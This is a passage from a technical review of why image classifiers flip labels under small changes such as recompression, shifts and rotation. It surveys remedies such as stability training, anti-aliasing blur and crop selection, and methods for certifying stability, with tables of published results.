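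A classifier can keep the same wrong label under every mild change. On the retinal scans, the four frozen convolutional networks classified only 62% to 65% of the images correctly, but their average label stability was 91% to 93%. Without the rotation, which left every scan unchanged, average stability would be about 90% to 92%.

ResNet-18 mislabeled 37.1% of the scans, while the average image change flipped only 8.7% of its labels. Even if only wrong labels had flipped, about 28% of the scans would have kept their wrong label.

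This is partly because the classes had different frequencies in training and testing. The last column shows a correction for this, which I explain below.

| Class | Share of training scans | Share of test scans | Correction to the logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.2% | 25% | −0.64 |
| Abnormal blood vessel growth | 34.4% | 25% | −0.32 |
| Swelling caused by diabetes | 10.5% | 25% | +0.87 |
| Drusen (deposits under the retina) | 8.0% | 25% | +1.14 |

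A network trained on few drusen scans learns to favor the common classes when a scan is ambiguous. ResNet-18 correctly labeled only 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other predictions. This is expected, because the network's bias affects the clean scan and the recompressed one in the same way.

If $\pi_j$ is the share of class $j$, the correction adds

$$\ln\frac{\pi_j^{\text{test}}}{\pi_j^{\text{train}}}$$

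to that class's logit. For drusen, this removes a handicap of about 1.8 relative to a normal scan. Kalita and Singh applied the correction to 33 runs, which included networks retrained on the scans. The share of drusen scans recognized rose from 14% to 53%, and the average gap between the combined score and accuracy narrowed from 26 percentage points to 16. The correction requires knowing how common each class is where the system will be used. When they estimated this from unlabeled scans, the gap narrowed only to 22 points.

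Kalita and Singh also reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat pictures from the data used to train ResNet-18's final layer. The network then recognized only 9% of the birds and cats, but its label stability on them was still 82%. This is good evidence that unequal class frequencies can cause stable errors. But they don't fully explain the results on the retinal scans, because a gap remained after the correction. The gap also remained when Kalita and Singh trained a network on the scans from scratch, so a mismatch with the original ImageNet training can't fully explain it either.

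A classifier can give a stable, correct label for the wrong reason. *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2021) tested for this by altering either the object in a picture or its background. It flagged a prediction if the label stayed the same with no drop in certainty after the object was removed, or if the label changed when only the background was altered. For each of 18 ImageNet classifiers, it flagged thousands of correct labels. Manual checks on a few models confirmed 64% of the flags from the first test and 96% from the second. Recompressing an image leaves the background in place, so a classifier that recognizes a computer mouse by the desk around it can easily pass a stability check.

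### Averaging the views instead of comparing them

The altered copies of a picture, often called views, can serve two purposes. A system can treat disagreement between them as a warning, as label stability does, or it can average their probabilities and use the result as its prediction and confidence. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* (2026), which concerns models that outline structures such as blood vessels, computes both from the original image and five flipped or rotated copies. If $p^{(k)}$ is the probability from view $k$, the average and the variance, a measure of disagreement, are

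$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}p^{(k)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad u = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(p^{(k)} - \bar{p}\right)^2$$

Suppose a classifier assigns "cat" probabilities of 95%, 90% and 92% to three views of one picture, and 52%, 51% and 53% to three views of another. For both pictures, the label is the same across views and the variance is low. Only the average probability, 92% against 52%, shows that the second label is doubtful.

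This may be why averaging worked better for Kalita and Singh. For the 14 networks trained on CIFAR-10, they averaged the predictions over mirrored copies of each image and copies shifted by two pixels. The averaged confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.920 for ordinary softmax confidence. For the 13 varied networks, averaging made no difference (0.865 for both), and agreement between the labels predicted for the different views scored only 0.742.

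Pocevičiūtė, Eilertsen and colleagues (2022) provide independent support in a study of cancer detection, *Generalisation effects of predictive uncertainty estimation in deep learning for digital pathology*. They trained ResNet-18 on tissue images from the Netherlands to find breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, then tested it on other Dutch images and on images from a Swedish hospital. They made 50 copies of each image with random changes in orientation, size, color, brightness, contrast, noise and blur. The table gives the AUROC for detecting the network's errors.

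| Test images | Softmax confidence, one view | Average over 50 views | Variance between 50 views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.798 | 0.807 | 0.812 |
| Sweden | 0.779 | 0.788 | 0.764 |

Disagreement was the best signal on images like those in training and the worst on images from the new hospital, where a warning would have been most useful. Averaging helped on both sets of images, but only by about 0.01. Pocevičiūtė and colleagues doubt that such small gains would matter in a clinic.

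Better error detection also doesn't guarantee better diagnoses. Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness of image-based diagnostic artificial intelligence*, studied classifiers that matched dermatologists at telling melanoma from harmless moles. In one set of 101 lesions, rotation, mirroring or a change in brightness or contrast led to conflicting predictions for 16. Staff had photographed 79 lesions in the set's source collection more than once, and 24 of these got conflicting predictions. Averaging predictions over altered copies, a possible remedy, didn't improve the classifier's ability to separate melanomas from moles.

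Averaging can also reduce accuracy sharply. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) averaged predictions over 50 altered copies of each small medical image and found that accuracy fell in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset. ResNet-18's accuracy on images of colorectal tissue dropped from 87.0% to 55.4%. The images were only 28 pixels wide, so a rotation of up to 15° altered many of their pixels, and the networks were trained on unaltered images. The pathology network, by contrast, was trained on the same kinds of alteration used in testing, which probably explains much of the difference. Medeiros recommends including the original image in the average and checking accuracy on separate labeled images before using the average.

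## What makes predictions steadier, and what does it cost?

Several methods prevent between a fifth and four fifths of flips. Some lower accuracy by up to five points, while others raise it slightly. Most of the evidence concerns shifts, and a method that works for shifts may not reduce flips caused by JPEG compression.

According to the flip inequality from Kalita and Singh, a label flips only if the logits move far enough to overcome the margin. Making predictions steadier therefore requires reducing that movement or widening the margin relative to it. Doubling every logit would double both the movement and the margin, so the classifier would look more confident but the same labels would flip.

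### Fixing the pipeline

The easiest remedy is to stop the pixels from changing. The product should use the same decoder, resize routine and color conversion as the training software, since mismatches lowered ResNet-50's accuracy by up to four points in the tests described earlier. Developers should also choose the input resolution using separate labeled images and then keep it fixed, because changing it alters the apparent size of every object.

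Compression is harder to control. Storing images as PNG files removes differences between JPEG decoders, but the raw photographs that Cidon and colleagues converted took up 6.5 MB each as PNGs and 1.5 MB as JPEGs. If PNGs take up too much space, saving all images with the same JPEG setting at least avoids differences between settings. The training images for every class should also have similar compression, so that the network can't learn to predict the label from it.

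None of this helps with differences that arise before the file reaches the product. A photograph from a messaging app has already lost detail, and saving it as a PNG doesn't restore it. Two photographs taken a second apart contain different sensor noise, and a hand-held camera also moves between shots. In the experiment described earlier, converting raw photographs from two phones with the same software reduced instability only slightly, and three of the five phones couldn't save raw photographs.

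Some products can also use a looser standard for a correct prediction. When Cidon and colleagues accepted a correct label anywhere in the top three, accuracy rose and instability fell, each by about 30%. This standard suits a search tool that offers suggestions, but not a system that must act on one label.

### Stability training

The next option is to train the network to give similar outputs for similar pictures. Zheng and colleagues introduced stability training for this purpose in 2016. Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce a number called the loss, and their method adds a second term to it:

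$$L(x, x') = L_0(x) + \alpha\, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big)$$

Here $L_0$ is the usual loss for the task, $x'$ is an altered copy of image $x$, $D$ measures how much the two outputs differ, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the second term. For classification, they used

$$D = -\sum_j P(j \mid x)\,\ln P(j \mid x')$$

where $P(j \mid x)$ is the probability of label $j$. One training step works as follows:

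1. Copy a labeled photograph and add random noise to every pixel of the copy.
2. Run the network on both versions.
3. Calculate the task loss from the original only.
4. Calculate $D$ from the two sets of probabilities.
5. Add the two terms and adjust the parameters slightly to reduce the total.

Suppose the correct label is "cat", and the network gives it 70% on the original and 50% on the copy, with the rest going to "dog". The task loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ and $D$ is 0.69, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the total is 0.43. Only 0.08 of the 0.69 comes from the disagreement. The other 0.61 would remain even if the copy also got 70%, because $D$ also penalizes uncertainty. Subtracting this 0.61 from $D$ gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the outputs agree.

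Zheng and colleagues tested the method on Inception, one of the best classifiers of its time:

| ImageNet test images | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, stability training |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 77.8% | 77.9% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 75.1% | 75.7% |
| JPEG, quality 10 | 61.1% | 67.9% |

The gain at quality 50 is small, and most photographs are compressed much less heavily than at quality 10. But the training used only random noise, so the improvement carried over to JPEG compression, which the network had not been trained on. The researchers didn't count flips, but they took a similar measurement on 650,000 web images, using a related network that computes embeddings. The share of images whose embedding moved by less than 0.1 under JPEG compression rose from 76% to 86%.

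Running the network on two versions of each image roughly doubles the computation in each training step. Zheng and colleagues avoided most of this extra computation by training the network normally and then applying the method only to its last layers, which they found worked equally well. The finished network takes no longer to run.

### Comparison with plain augmentation

Data augmentation is a simpler method in which developers add altered copies to the training images and teach the network the correct label for each, without comparing its outputs. It works well for shifts. When Zhang trained a VGG network on CIFAR-10 without augmentation, the network gave two randomly shifted copies of the same image different labels 11.9% of the time. Training on shifted images reduced this to 3.4% and raised accuracy on unshifted images from 91.6% to 93.4%.

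Training on noisy images can hurt performance, especially when the noise is strong. In an image-ranking task, Zheng and colleagues found that adding noisy training images lowered the score from 7,312 to 6,300, and stronger noise lowered it to 5,065. Their method therefore calculates the task loss only on the original image.

Laermann, Samek and Strodthoff (2019) directly compared data augmentation with stability training in *Achieving Generalizable Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Stability Training*. They further trained a ResNet-18, already trained on 200 ImageNet classes, with one method or the other. With random noise, the best augmented network was more accurate at the noise level they considered typical, but stability training did better at other levels. Some augmentation settings also greatly reduced accuracy on clean images. Leaving half the training images unaltered limited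 this loss but also reduced the benefit.

The results for unfamiliar changes matter more to a developer who can't predict how users will process their images. When Laermann and colleagues trained networks on resized images and tested them on JPEG compression, some augmentation settings made accuracy much worse, while stability training was less sensitive to its settings. Stability training might have had an advantage because it processed two images per step. But doubling the length of augmentation training in the noise experiment barely improved the best augmented network. These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show which method prevents more flips.

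### Training for differences between phones

Cidon and colleagues fine-tuned MobileNetV2 (trained the existing network further) on Samsung photographs from their five-phone experiment. The stability term compared either the embeddings or the probabilities of a photograph and its altered copy, which came from one of four sources. To measure label changes, they counted the images that the network classified correctly on only one of two phones, the Samsung or an iPhone.

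| Source of the second picture | Instability, comparing embeddings | Instability, comparing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary fine-tuning) | 7.2% | 6.6% |
| Random noise | 5.1% | 4.8% |
| Simulated phone processing | 5.1% | 4.5% |
| Ten iPhone photographs per class | 4.2% | 5.7% |
| The matching iPhone photograph | 3.9% | 6.3% |

The largest reduction is 46%, from 7.2% to 3.9%. The paper's headline figure is 75%, probably measured against the network before any fine-tuning. If so, much of that improvement came from ordinary training on similar photographs.

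The exact results are all multiples of about 0.3 percentage points, which suggests a test set of about 330 images. The number of images with unstable predictions would then have fallen from about 24 to 13, and most of the differences between the four sources would be a few images. The overall reduction is still believable, because every version with a stability term did better than ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy also rose slightly.

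Simulated processing, which randomly varies hue, contrast, brightness, saturation and JPEG quality, is the most practical option because it needs no photographs from the new phone. A developer who can collect ten photographs per class may do slightly better, but would have to collect them again for each new phone.

### Blurring before subsampling

Changing a network's design can remove part of the cause of its sensitivity to shifts, rather than training it to tolerate them. In the earlier example with eight numbers, subsampling turned a one-position shift into a large difference. Zhang's remedy is to blur the values just before discarding half of them. With the blur, the two signals become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. Both average 0.75, whereas without the blur one average was twice the other.

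Zhang trained ResNet-50 with this blur and compared it with the standard pretrained version on ImageNet-P, the benchmark of small steps between frames.

| | Standard ResNet-50 | With blur |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images | 76.2% | 77.0% |
| Flips per step, one-pixel shift | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Flips per step, change of scale | 11.3% | 9.5% |
| Flips per step, Gaussian noise | 14.0% | 12.4% |
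| Flips per step, brightness | 3.0% | 3.2% |
| Flips per step, average of ten changes | 7.9% | 6.9% |

The blur reduced flips for nine of the ten changes, although it was designed only for shifts. It also lowered the average error on JPEG-compressed images from 46.3% to 42.8%. In a timing test on a small VGG network, the widest blur added 12% to the running time. The main drawback is that developers have to retrain the network.

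Learning the blur during training, instead of fixing it in advance, lowered consistency under shifts and left accuracy about the same. This is probably because ordinary training doesn't reward consistency.

### Networks built for exact stability

Blurring makes the two subsampled signals more similar but not identical. In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) removed the remaining difference by changing which values the network keeps.

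A network can halve a list of numbers by keeping the values in either the odd or the even positions. A standard network always keeps the same positions, so after a one-position shift it keeps the values it previously discarded. Chaman and Dokmanić's network compares the two sets of values and keeps the one with the larger sum of squares. In the earlier example, the original signal before subsampling was 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1, which splits into 0 1 0 1 and 1 1 1 1. The shifted signal splits into the same two sets, apart from a shift within one of them, so the network keeps 1 1 1 1 both times. For an image, it chooses among four grids.

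They tested ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with shifts of up to three pixels. The table gives the share of cases in which the label changed.

| Network | Cyclic shifts | Shifted crops | Cyclic shifts of upside-down images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.1% | 9.2% | Not reported |
| Standard, trained on shifted images | 2.2% | Not reported | 15.1% |
| Blur | 1.8% | 4.9% | 10.8% |
| Grid selection | 0% | 4.9% | 0% |
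| Grid selection and blur | 0% | 3.8% | 0% |

The last column shows results for images unlike those in training. Augmentation and blur lost much of their benefit on these images, while grid selection remained exact because it doesn't depend on what the network has learned. Grid selection also raised accuracy on upright images from 92.0% to 94.0%.

However, grid selection did no better than blur on shifted crops. Unlike a cyclic shift, a real camera movement brings in new pixels at the border. Each layer combines neighboring values, so the difference spreads inward. The new pixels can also change which grid has the larger values, and the layer then keeps different values across the whole image. Surrounding the image with enough blank pixels would reduce the spread but would take more memory and computation.

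### Choosing the crop before running the network

Shifman and Weiss address realistic shifts without changing the network. Their method selects part of the image in a way that small shifts rarely affect:

1. Consider every 140-pixel square inside the 224-pixel image. There are 85 positions in each direction, or 7,225 squares.
2. Score each square by multiplying its pixels by a fixed set of numbers and adding the results.
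3. Discard squares at the edge of the range and those that don't score higher than all eight of their neighbors.
4. Run the network on the remaining square with the highest score.

If the camera moves by one pixel, nearly all the squares appear in both images with the same pixels and scores. The method usually selects the same square, and the network gives the same label because its input is identical. The square doesn't have to be centered on the object. One version of the method favors regions that stand out from their surroundings, but another uses random numbers for the scoring and works almost as well.

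For an image $n$ pixels wide and squares $k$ pixels wide, the chance that no shift of up to $\Delta$ pixels changes the label is at least

$$\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

This assumes that the winning square is equally likely to be anywhere. With the sizes above and one-pixel shifts, the original and shifted images together cover 87 positions in each direction, and 83 of these are available in every image. The limit is therefore $(83/87)^2$, or 91%. Larger squares preserve more of the image but leave fewer positions to choose from. Selecting a 224-pixel square from a 256-pixel image should not reduce accuracy compared with standard preprocessing, but it lowers the limit to 78%.

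Here are the results before and after adding the version that looks for regions that stand out. ConvNeXt is a newer convolutional network than ResNet.

| Network | Accuracy | Different label, random one-pixel shift | Different label, worst one-pixel shift | Different nearest picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 84.1% → 82.4% | 2.4% → 0.5% | 6.6% → 1.2% | 37.6% → 4.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3% → 65.8% | 5.6% → 0.8% | 14.6% → 2.2% | 43.0% → 5.4% |
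| ConvNeXt, large | 83.5% → 78.9% | 2.1% → 0.6% | 5.7% → 1.5% | 34.4% → 5.0% |
| ConvNeXt, tiny | 78.3% → 72.9% | 3.9% → 0.8% | 10.2% → 2.1% | 40.8% → 5.7% |

Shifman and Weiss summarize this as fewer than 5% failures for about a 1% drop in accuracy. That summary describes DINOv2, whose accuracy fell by closer to 1.7 points, and a failure here means that the nearest picture changed, not the label. The two ConvNeXt networks lost about five points of accuracy, which is a large loss if their labels already rarely changed.

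Scoring every square adds at most about 425 million multiplications, roughly a tenth of what ResNet-50 needs for one image. The network then processes only 39% as many pixels as usual. Unlike the steering method for vision-language models, this method needs no access to the network's internal values.

The method has a narrow purpose. Its benefit shrinks for larger shifts. At nine pixels, random shifts changed DINOv2's label 2.8% of the time with the method and 4.1% without it. The method also handles only whole-pixel shifts, while real cameras can move by fractions of a pixel. JPEG compression alters the pixels in every square, so the method may select a different square, and even if it selects the same one, the network's input has changed.

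### Averaging over several views

A system can instead run the network on several altered copies of the image and average the probabilities. If the copies' random errors were independent, averaging four copies would halve the typical error, and averaging 100 would reduce it to a tenth. Averaging would not remove errors that all the copies share.

Averaging predictions over altered copies of an image requires running the network once per copy. For a 32×32-pixel image, averaging over all 1,024 cyclic shifts would make predictions exactly stable under those shifts, but Zhang notes that it takes 1,024 times the computation. The averaging experiments in the previous section measured accuracy or error detection, not how often predictions flipped, and in some of them accuracy fell a lot. Averaging is therefore hard to recommend for stability alone, although averaging over noisy copies can also support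 the mathematical guarantees in the next section.

### Fine-tuning foundation models

Foundation models such as CLIP serve many products at once, so a change that stabilizes their embeddings must not make them less useful. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a CLIP transformer with two loss terms. If $f$ is the original model, $f'$ the new one and $P(x,k)$ image $x$ compressed at a random quality $k$, then over a set of $N$ images

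$$L_1 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \cos\big(f'(x), f'(P(x,k))\big) \qquad L_2 = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \cos\big(f(x), f'(x)\big)$$

Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity of two embeddings. Reducing $L_1$ brings the embeddings of the clean and compressed images closer together, and reducing $L_2$ keeps the new embedding of the clean image close to the original one. Training minimizes $L_1 + \lambda L_2$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of $L_2$ relative to $L_1$.

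The researchers used 20,000 ImageNet images without their labels and went through them 50 times. The radius in the table is the measure of spread described earlier.

| Model | Radius under JPEG compression | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.084 | 68.4% |
| $\lambda = 5$ | 0.07 | 68.3% |
| $\lambda = 1$ | 0.06 | 68.0% |
| $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.05 | 66.6% |
| $\lambda = 0$ | 0.01 | 0.2% |

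With $\lambda = 1$, the radius shrank by more than a quarter and accuracy fell by 0.4 points. Liu and colleagues didn't report how many labels flipped after fine-tuning, or whether the model became steadier under changes other than JPEG compression. A smaller radius should mean fewer flips, but only if the embeddings of different classes stay as far apart as before.

### When stability training goes too far

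The model in the last row of the table is the most stable, but it is useless because it is about as accurate as guessing among 1,000 classes, which would be right 0.1% of the time. Without $L_2$, the easiest way to reduce the loss is to give every image nearly the same embedding. If all embeddings were identical, $L_1$ would reach its best possible value of −1, even though the model could no longer tell a dog from a bottle.

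Adding a task loss prevents this total failure, but milder forms can remain. The stability term doesn't use the altered image's correct label, so it penalizes different predictions for the two images even when their correct labels differ. If random crops sometimes remove the bottle, the network learns to answer "bottle" for the table behind it. Large color changes could teach a fruit classifier to ignore ripeness, and strong blur could teach a medical classifier to ignore small deposits in the retina. Average accuracy might hardly change if the affected class is rare.

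A network designed to be exactly stable doesn't necessarily make useful predictions. Chaman and Dokmanić's network was perfectly consistent under cyclic shifts even before training. On upside-down images, it was still perfectly consistent under these shifts but only 45% accurate. Developers should check accuracy for each class and test pairs of similar images with different correct labels, such as a ripe and an unripe tomato. If both images in a pair get the same label more often after stability training, the network has become less sensitive to a difference that matters.

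### Choosing a remedy

The results below come from different networks and tests, so they show how much each remedy helped in its own tests, but not which remedy is best overall.

| Remedy | Change in flips or the nearest measure | Change in clean accuracy | Extra computation | Changes not used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared conversion of raw photographs, Cidon and colleagues | Instability between two phones down 11.5% | Little change | Larger files to store and convert | Not applicable |
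| Stability training with simulated processing, Cidon and colleagues | Instability 6.6% → 4.5% | Slight gain | More work in training, none in use | Helped with a phone not used in training |
| Blur, Zhang | One-pixel flips 4.9% → 3.8% | +0.9 points | 12% in use on a small network, plus retraining | Helped with nine of ten changes |
| Grid selection, Chaman and Dokmanić | Flips under shifted crops 9.2% → 4.9% | +2.3 points | Retraining | Exact for cyclic shifts only |
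| Crop selection with DINOv2, Shifman and Weiss | One-pixel flips 2.4% → 0.5% | −1.7 points | One scoring step, no retraining | Tested only on shifts |
| Fine-tuning of CLIP, Liu and colleagues | Radius 0.084 → 0.06 | −0.4 points | Fine-tuning on 20,000 images | Not reported |

When a product's camera moves slightly between pictures, crop selection is the quickest remedy to try, provided the loss of accuracy is acceptable for that network. A team already training a convolutional network has good reason to include blur, which improved both stability and accuracy. For compression and differences between phones, the evidence favors stability training on realistic changes after developers have fixed the pipeline. Nobody seems to have tested all these remedies, alone and in combination, on one modern network, so developers will have to measure the flip rate and accuracy on their own images before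 and after each step.

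## Can stability be proved or statistically demonstrated?

Software can prove that no rotation of up to 10 degrees changes a small network's label for a particular image. At the scale of ImageNet, the available proofs apply to modified classifiers that are usually less accurate. No one seems to have published a general method for proving stability under JPEG compression.

Three different claims about stability can sound alike:

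- No change in a defined set flips this image's label. The set might be every rotation between −10° and 10°.
- A new image flips with at most a stated probability, provided it comes from the same source as the images used to set the limit.
- Flips were rare in a test, for example 3 in 10,000 images.

A mathematical guarantee that a label won't flip is called a certificate. It can be absolute or hold with a stated probability, and it is unrelated to certification by a regulator.

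### Trying every version

If the set of changes is finite, the simplest way to prove stability is to run the classifier on every version of the image. There are only 25 ways to shift an image by up to two whole pixels horizontally and vertically, counting no shift. The same approach works for a single JPEG encoder with quality settings from 1 to 100. If all 100 copies get the original label, no quality setting of that encoder changes that image's label.

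The number of versions to check grows quickly when changes are applied in sequence. Two compressions in a row give 10,000 combinations, and resizing to one of 50 sizes between them gives 500,000. The proof also covers only changes made to the file the product received. *Compression as an Adversarial Amplifier Through Decision Space Reduction* (2026) describes compression as discarding information and typically having no inverse. If a messaging app compressed a photograph before the product received it, the check covers later recompression but can't show which label the original would have had.

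### Bounds for rotation and scaling

A rotation angle can take infinitely many values, so nobody can try them all. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, solve this with a program called DeepG. It calculates two straight lines for each pixel, one that stays below the pixel's brightness at every angle and one that stays above it. They illustrate the lower line with one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns by 0 to 45 degrees (0 to 0.79 radians):

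1. Rotate the digit by a few sample angles. At 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7 radians, the pixel's brightness is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44.
2. Find the line that fits most closely beneath these five points. For angle $\varphi$, it is $1.07 - 0.90\varphi$.
3. Calculate how far the true brightness could dip below the line between the samples, using a limit on how fast it can change with the angle. Here the answer is 0.08, with a tolerance of 0.02.
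4. Lower the line by 0.10. The result, $0.97 - 0.90\varphi$, is below the true brightness at every angle in the range.

The lines for all the pixels enclose every rotated version of the image. A second program, the verifier, then follows this region through the network's layers and calculates a lower and an upper limit for each logit. If the lower limit for the correct label $c$ is above the upper limit for every other label,

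$$\underline{z}_c > \overline{z}_j \quad \text{for every } j \neq c,$$

then no rotation in the range can change the label.

The region also contains pictures that no rotation produces, so a proof can fail even when no rotation changes the label. Balunović and colleagues tested the method on a digit classifier trained with shifted digits. For shifts of up to two pixels, including fractions of a pixel, they proved that 46.5% of the correctly classified digits would keep their label. A random search found errors for 4.0%, which left about half undecided. Additional training against adversarial noise raised the proven share to 77.0%. With ordinary training it was 12.0%, so developers usually have to train a network in a way that makes the proof easier.

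DeepG certified 87.8% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 images for rotations of up to 10°. The network was 71.2% accurate, so about 62.5% of all images were both correctly classified and certified. The largest network in the study was a version of ResNet-18. The verifier took almost 28 minutes per image to check it for rotations of up to 2°, and the network was 40.2% accurate after training designed for certification.

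Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, made the calculation much faster. They work at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA and want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their program, Super-DeepG, replaces DeepG's step-by-step searches with formulas that a graphics processor can evaluate for all pixels at once. On CIFAR-10 with rotations of up to 10°, the time per image fell from 2,390 seconds to 7.6 with equivalent settings, and to 1.9 with fewer sample angles. Part of the speedup comes from the graphics processor, which DeepG can't use.

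| Images | Change | Network's accuracy | Correct and certified | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | Rotation up to 30° | 98% | 98% | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation up to 10° | 74% | 65% | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling up to 1% | 79% | 75% | 0.2 |
| TinyImageNet | Rotation up to 5° | 26% | 13% | 1.3 |
| TinyImageNet | Scaling up to 2% | 26% | 16% | 0.5 |

TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64-pixel images and 200 classes. The networks in the last two rows were trained specifically for certification, yet they misclassify about three quarters of the images even without rotation or scaling. These are among the best recent results for absolute proofs, but the networks are still far from usable on ordinary photographs.

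The range of changes covered is growing slowly. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) addresses changes of camera viewpoint, whereas earlier bounds of this type covered only transformations within the image plane. JPEG compression doesn't fit the method easily, because the third step above needs a limit on how fast a pixel's value can change. JPEG rounds its coefficients, so a tiny change of setting can change a pixel's value abruptly.

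### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids analyzing the network's layers. It builds a new classifier that runs the network on many randomly altered copies of an image and returns the most common label. The original method added random noise to the pixels. Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2021), in *TSS*, adapted it to blur, brightness, contrast, shifts, rotation and scaling. For brightness, with pixel values between 0 and 1, it works like this:

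1. Choose a spread $\sigma$, such as 0.4.
2. Make 100,000 copies of the image and brighten or darken each by a random amount from a normal distribution with that spread.
3. Run the network on every copy and count the labels.
4. Calculate a lower limit $p$ on the winning label's true share of the votes. The limit allows for chance in the sampling and holds with 99.9% confidence.
5. If $p$ is above 50%, the winning label is certain to survive any brightness shift smaller than

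$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into standard deviations, as before.

Suppose someone brightens the image by $b$ before the vote. The random shifts then center on $b$ instead of zero, but the two sets of copies still overlap heavily. The winning label's share can't drop below

$$\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{b}{\sigma}\right)$$

With $p$ at 90%, $\sigma$ at 0.4 and a shift of 0.4, the label keeps at least 61% of the votes, so it still wins. It could lose its majority only if the shift reached about 0.51.

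The argument works because two brightness shifts in a row equal one larger shift. Gaussian blurs also combine, but their squared radii add up, so a blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5. Whole-pixel shifts of the image add up too, as long as the software fills the border with a mirror image of the picture.

#### Why interpolation makes rotation and resizing harder

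Rotating a picture by 15° twice does not give the same pixels as rotating it by 30° once. Most rotated pixels fall between the old grid positions, so the software interpolates by averaging neighboring values, and the second rotation averages them again. Scaling has the same problem, and the overlap argument no longer applies.

Li and colleagues therefore return to pixel noise for these changes:

1. Rotate the image to many closely spaced angles.
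2. Smooth the classifier with pixel noise and calculate, for each rotated copy, the pixel distance within which the label can't change. Let $R$ be the smallest of these distances.
3. Calculate an upper limit $M$ on the pixel distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest sampled one.
4. If every sampled copy gets the original label and $M < R$, the certificate covers the whole range.

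Covering the gaps between angles takes strong noise, which makes the images harder to classify. The table shows how this affects accuracy on 500 ImageNet photographs. An ordinary network of the same design was 74.4% accurate.

| Change | Range | Accuracy of the smoothed classifier on clean images | Correct and certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | Up to 40% | 72.2% | 70.0% |
| Gaussian blur | Radius up to 6 pixels | 59.2% | 51.6% |
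| Shift, mirrored border | Up to 100 pixels | 72.6% | 50.0% |
| Rotation | Up to 30° | 46.2% | 30.4% |
| Scaling | Up to 30% | 50.8% | 26.4% |

On CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was 87.0% for brightness changes of up to 40%, 70.6% for rotations of up to 10° and 58.8% for scaling of up to 30%. These ranges are far wider than those in most of the flip-rate tests.

A certificate doesn't always make the classifier more reliable in practice. Li and colleagues also searched for the most damaging scaling within the range. The ordinary network still classified 49.8% of the photographs correctly, while the smoothed network, whose stability was provable, classified only 36.4% correctly.

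The certificate also applies only to the classifier that takes the vote, not to a product that runs the original network once per image. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took roughly 200 to 2,000 seconds. The 99.9% confidence level means there is up to a 0.1% chance of error per image. The brightness certificate assumes that pixel values can exceed the maximum, but real software caps them.

#### Whether smoothing can cover JPEG

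Smoothing with pixel noise in principle covers any change that moves the image less than the certified distance, including JPEG compression, but the distances are too short in practice. With 100,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, $p$ can be at most 99.993%, even if every copy gets the same label. The certified distance is then about $3.8\sigma$, or 1.9 for the noise level that Li and colleagues used for rotation.

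In tests by Kalita and Singh, JPEG compression at quality 75 moved scene photographs by an average distance of 7.5, measured at the network's input. Guaranteeing stability over that distance would take a $\sigma$ of about 2, but the smoothed classifier's accuracy on ImageNet had already fallen to 32.2% at a $\sigma$ of 1.

#### Smoothing in 2026

A newer method, described in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026), finds the 500 training images most similar to the one being tested and adds noise only in the directions in which those images vary. With this method, a smile classifier kept a certified accuracy of 92% on 100 portraits, at a noise setting where its certified accuracy fell to 45% with ordinary smoothing.

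The two figures cover different sets of changes, because the noise settings scale differently and the new certificate covers only combinations of those directions. JPEG errors would almost certainly have some component outside those directions, so the certificate is of little use for recompression, although it may be useful for natural variation between faces.

*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the vote share in a single run per image. It then subtracts a safety allowance calculated on separate images. Certified accuracy stayed within 0.84 percentage points of the full vote, which needed up to 10,000 runs per image. Because of the preparation required, the method saves computation overall only after about 100,000 images. It certifies against added noise only, and its guarantee also depends on new images resembling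 those used to set the allowance.

### A probability limit from the margin

Kalita and Singh use the same kind of allowance to give a guarantee for an unmodified network. Their method uses conformal prediction, a family of techniques that turn past measurements into probability limits. It relies on the fact that a label can flip only if its margin is at most $\sqrt{2}$ times the length of the logit displacement (the flip inequality).

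1. Collect calibration images from the source that the product will serve. They don't need labels.
2. Apply every change of interest to each image and record the longest logit displacement, multiplied by $\sqrt{2}$. Call this number the image's reach.
3. Choose a risk level $\beta$, such as 5%. With $n$ calibration images, sort the reaches from smallest to largest and take the one at position $(n+1)(1-\beta)$, rounded up. This is the threshold.
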